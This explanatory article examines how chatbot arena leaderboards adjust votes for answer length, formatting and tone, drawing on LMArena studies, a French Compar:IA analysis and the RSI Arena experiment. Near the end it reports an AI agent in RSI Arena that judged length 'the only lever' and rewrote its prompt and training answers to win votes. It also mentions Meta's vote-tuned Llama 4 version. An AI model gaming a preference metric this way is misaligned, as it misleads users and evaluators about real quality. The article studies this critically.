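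Angelopoulos contributed to *Agent Arena*, in which Yekollu, Bohra and colleagues applied this to votes on agents. In one of their examples, an agent built from GPT-4o, Brave Search and the LangChain framework faces one built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia and LlamaIndex. Suppose the first agent's components have strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's have 0.6, −0.1 and 0.1. The totals are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first agent has log-odds of 0.2 and a 55% chance of winning. Because the formula only adds strengths, a tool adds the same amount whichever model uses it, so the formula can't represent a model that is unusually good with one particular tool.

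The extension has a batch version and an online version. The batch version fits all past votes at once and adds a penalty for large strengths. The penalty matters when components always appear together. If GPT-4o never appeared without Brave Search, raising one strength by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3 would leave every prediction unchanged. Yekollu and colleagues used an L2 penalty, which is based on squared strengths and would split the credit equally between the two. This gives a single answer but no evidence about which component deserves the credit. Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggested an L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values. It would not choose between the possible splits if both strengths were positive.

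The online version updates the strengths after each vote. Apart from the penalty, it applies the Elo update to every component, so all components on one side move by the same amount and those on the other side move by that amount in the opposite direction.

If the strengths are stable, the batch version's estimates converge to them as votes accumulate. The online version's estimates keep fluctuating, but they can track players who improve, as Elo ratings do in chess. Angelopoulos and colleagues reported the online version's use in RedTeam Arena, a game in which players try to make models produce certain phrases. The game ranks players, models and phrases together.

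Another problem with the 2024 version of Agent Arena was that GPT-4o picked the two agents it judged best suited to each task, so a tool could look strong because it tended to get easier tasks or better partners. In June 2026 Arena launched a new Agent Arena leaderboard that doesn't use pairwise votes. It is designed to choose an agent's components independently and at random, and to compare results such as users' approval and recovery from errors. Random choice keeps a component from benefiting systematically from its partners or tasks, but the first leaderboard covered only the main model that directs each agent.

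## What the style-adjusted score measures

In the original LMSYS post, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang expected style control to bring a model's score closer to its "intrinsic ability". Whether it does depends on why longer answers win votes. Some long answers are padded, and voters mistake their length for quality. Others are long because the model wrote out a correct derivation, so adjusting for length discounts part of what made them better.

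### Padding and derivations

Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times, and A's answer is always either one unit longer than B's or the same length:

| A's answer | Battles | A's wins | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit longer | 800 | 600 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Same length | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 |

A wins 70% of all battles, a raw lead of 147 points. When the regression includes a column for length, it fits the table exactly with equal strengths for the two models and a length coefficient of 1.10, so the adjusted lead is zero.

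Two situations could produce this table. In the first, A repeats itself in 800 answers and voters like the extra text. The models are then equally good, and the adjusted score is right. In the second, A works through 800 problems step by step, which helps it get more of them right, and voters prefer it for that reason. A is then the better model, and the adjustment has removed its whole lead. The votes, model names and lengths are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which case is true.

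An experiment would distinguish the two cases. If the site padded B's answers in those 800 battles to the length of A's, without changing their content, B would do as well as A in the first case and still lose 75% of the time in the second. Real votes probably reflect a mix of the two. If length were the only complication, a score that included the benefit of useful length but not of padding would fall between the raw score and the adjusted one.

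A confounder influences both the thing being studied and the outcome, while a mediator is a factor through which the thing being studied affects the outcome. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang treated length as a confounder, while conceding that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Length is better described as a mediator, because the model determines how long its answer is. The raw score reflects everything about a model's answers that wins votes, while the adjusted score is meant to leave out the effects of length and formatting. The adjustment is reliable only if no factor missing from the regression affects both style and votes.

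Their list of limitations includes one factor missing from the analysis, a written chain of reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. They described the analysis as "still observational" and planned randomized trials of length, Markdown and other features. No such trial seems to have appeared. Arena's changelog, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, doesn't list one, and Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent were still calling for one in *What Wins a Vote?* (September 2026).

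### Tone and the choice of features

In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Angelopoulos, Connor Chen, Chiang and Li extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, instructing it to ignore the user's messages. They then added a column to the regression for each class and one for the number of emojis.

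| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 |

Length still had the largest coefficient, worth about 41 points on the Arena scale, compared with 5 for a very positive tone. Emojis made almost no difference once the regression included tone and length. Even so, adding the extra features moved some prominent models. Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

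The study also published win rates by tone, which show much larger gaps but don't account for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 98 points. Chen and colleagues had observed that recent models were more expressive than their predecessors, so part of that lead may come from newer models beating older ones.

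Tone is also hard to separate from content. The study's example of a negative answer is a fussy reply to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has. It gives seven when the correct answer is one, so a voter who rejected it may have objected to the error rather than the tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributed to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. Rudeness is part of a good answer to that request, but an adjustment for tone would treat it as style.

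Adding a feature to the regression means deciding that it shouldn't count towards a model's score. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang mentioned words associated with refusal as a possible style feature. Including them would stop a model from losing points for declining to answer, which might suit someone comparing writing ability but not someone who needs the answer. The regression would even adjust for correctness if a column for it were added. The votes can show how strongly a feature correlates with winning, but the people who run the leaderboard have to decide whether it belongs in the score.

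### The default ranking and its exceptions

Style control began as an option. A leaderboard snapshot of 18 May 2025, reproduced in *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), a report on a Tencent model, still orders models by raw score and lists the style-controlled rank in a side column. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses Arena's method for its own vote, says style-controlled scores became the default in May 2025. The switch therefore came in the second half of that month, most likely with the redesigned site that LMArena (2025) launched on 27 May. The company's relaunch post describes style control as a feature of the site but doesn't announce it as the default.

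The search leaderboard's return to raw scores in August 2025 makes sense, because search answers include citations and retrieved material, and a longer answer may contain more of what the model found. But longer answers could also contain more content for many requests on the text leaderboard, which uses one length coefficient for translations, essays and mathematics.

In May 2026, Arena added two terms, one for an answer's position and one for whether its model comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. These are easier to defend as corrections for bias than the term for length. The site can swap two answers without changing a word of either, so any effect of position is unrelated to their quality. An effect of length could reflect quality, because lengthening an answer changes its content.

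The company advantage is also unearned, since it depends on which chat the site happened to convert, but this case is less clear-cut. People who chose to chat with a company's model may like how it answers, or may reasonably want the conversation to continue in the same way. The adjustment removes the effect of these preferences along with any unfair advantage.

### The French test

The most detailed outside test of style control uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 French-language votes, leaving out ties, and ranked 116 models. They measured each answer as it stood when the user voted, so later turns of the conversation couldn't affect the results.

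They first controlled for formatting alone. An answer one standard deviation ahead in its use of bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, worth about 30 points. Also controlling for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure reduced this to 11%, or about 18 points. The larger model used slightly fewer battles because it required more measurements, but that hardly explains the drop, since the formatting-only estimate on those same battles was 20%. As in Arena's 2024 regressions, the estimated effect is split among features that tend to occur together.

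Arena's version of style control doesn't include vocabulary variety, which had a stronger association with winning than bold did in the full regression. Each standard deviation of added variety was associated with 17% higher odds of winning. The measure counts distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, so it hardly depends on total length. Varied vocabulary might reflect polish, but it might also come from precise technical terms, which are arguably substance.

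The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The public Compar:IA leaderboard, which uses style control by default, showed similar shifts in July 2026: GPT-5.3 was 47th on raw votes and first after adjustment, while Mistral Medium went from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues pointed out that this belief comes from other evaluations and prior expectations, so it can't independently confirm the ranking.

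To get better evidence, they compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that test capability without using votes. If style control brought scores closer to substance, the adjusted rankings should agree with these benchmarks more closely. The rank correlations for four of them were:

| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
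| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. The 95% interval for each change includes zero, and the seven results are not independent because the same models recur across benchmarks. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved most on the public leaderboard. These results don't establish that style control makes rankings worse. But if it greatly improved agreement with capability tests, the improvement should have been visible on the broader benchmarks, and there is no sign of one.

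Models with higher raw ratings also tended to use more formatting on average, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because formatting itself attracts votes or because better models organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues concluded that their data couldn't separate the two explanations. They advised arenas to publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side, state what the adjustment removes, and run experiments that vary the presentation of identical content. Arena already publishes both rankings for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, although most visitors probably look only at the default.

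Their data also suggest a problem with the shared style coefficients. In the full regression, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when the user voted after one turn, but only 3% after several. Users choose whether to continue, so conversation length may not cause the difference. If Arena's voters behave similarly, a single coefficient corrects too little in short conversations and too much in long ones. The converted chats have also added more battles with earlier context.

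### A test with ten closely related models

In October 2026 Huang, Wang and colleagues applied style control to a much smaller vote. Ten AI agents had each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors compared the chatbots blind. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes overall. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were similar in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

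Style control narrowed the spread between the best and worst of the ten from 365 points to 208. It also erased a 21-point gap between the best of them and NVIDIA's own chatbot built on the same base. Style may not account for all of that 43% reduction in the spread, because some of the short answers were probably just bad. The lowest-rated model gave answers of under 150 characters a fifth of the time, and it still came last after the adjustment raised its score by 91 points.

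As in the French study, style control didn't improve agreement with capability tests. The correlation between benchmark progress and human ratings was 0.73 before the adjustment and 0.72 after. This is weak evidence on its own because it comes from only ten models and 795 votes.

The coefficient for length rose from 0.17 in the first round of voting to 0.39 in a second round about a week later, after the agents had trained their models further. The coefficients for lists were 0.29 and 0.22, compared with 0.03 in Arena's 2024 figures. Small samples explain some of this variation, since the first-round interval for length ran from slightly below zero to 0.37. The differences still suggest that an arena shouldn't use another's coefficients or assume that its own will stay the same as models change.

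### Presentation as a fault and as a virtue

Critics of the leaderboard say that its voters reward the wrong things. Goedecke argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that people can no longer reliably judge the content of strong models' answers, so they fall back on length, friendliness and emojis. According to The Decoder, the former OpenAI engineer Andrej Karpathy had similar doubts because a Gemini model that disappointed him in use ranked first by a wide margin, while Claude 3.5, one of the best in his daily work, ranked much lower.

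Goedecke's main example is Llama 4 Maverick. Meta submitted a version that wrote long, emoji-filled answers, and it reached second place. The version Meta released publicly ranked 32nd. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the first version to optimize for human preference. The episode shows that tuning a model for votes can raise its rank considerably, but not how much of the gain came from style, because the two versions were different models and may also have differed in content.

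If Goedecke is right about voters' judgment, style control can't fully solve the problem. It can compare answers of equal length, but it still relies on voters to notice which one is correct. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), an analysis of LMArena data, found that users often vote on problems where their preferences don't reliably reflect correctness. The regression doesn't penalize a confident falsehood that has the same length and formatting as a true answer. Arena has since launched a separate leaderboard that considers both factuality and preference.

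There is also a good case for counting presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang themselves wrote that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". A numbered list, for example, helps a reader find one step in a set of instructions. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they learned. Those participants were learning from teaching materials rather than choosing between chatbots, but the finding suggests that not all formatting is decoration.

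Goedecke would reply that someone voting on two answers for fun may enjoy the longer one, while someone using a model to debug a program wants the fix. This seems right for some tasks, and it suggests that how a leaderboard should treat length depends on what its reader plans to do. The raw score may be more useful to someone choosing a chatbot for conversation.

A ranking based on raw votes rewards developers for making answers longer. In the second round of the RSI Arena experiment, the agents received the votes on their own models and retrained the models. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses. Style control reduces the reward for length, but developers can still gain from any feature that voters like and the regression leaves out.
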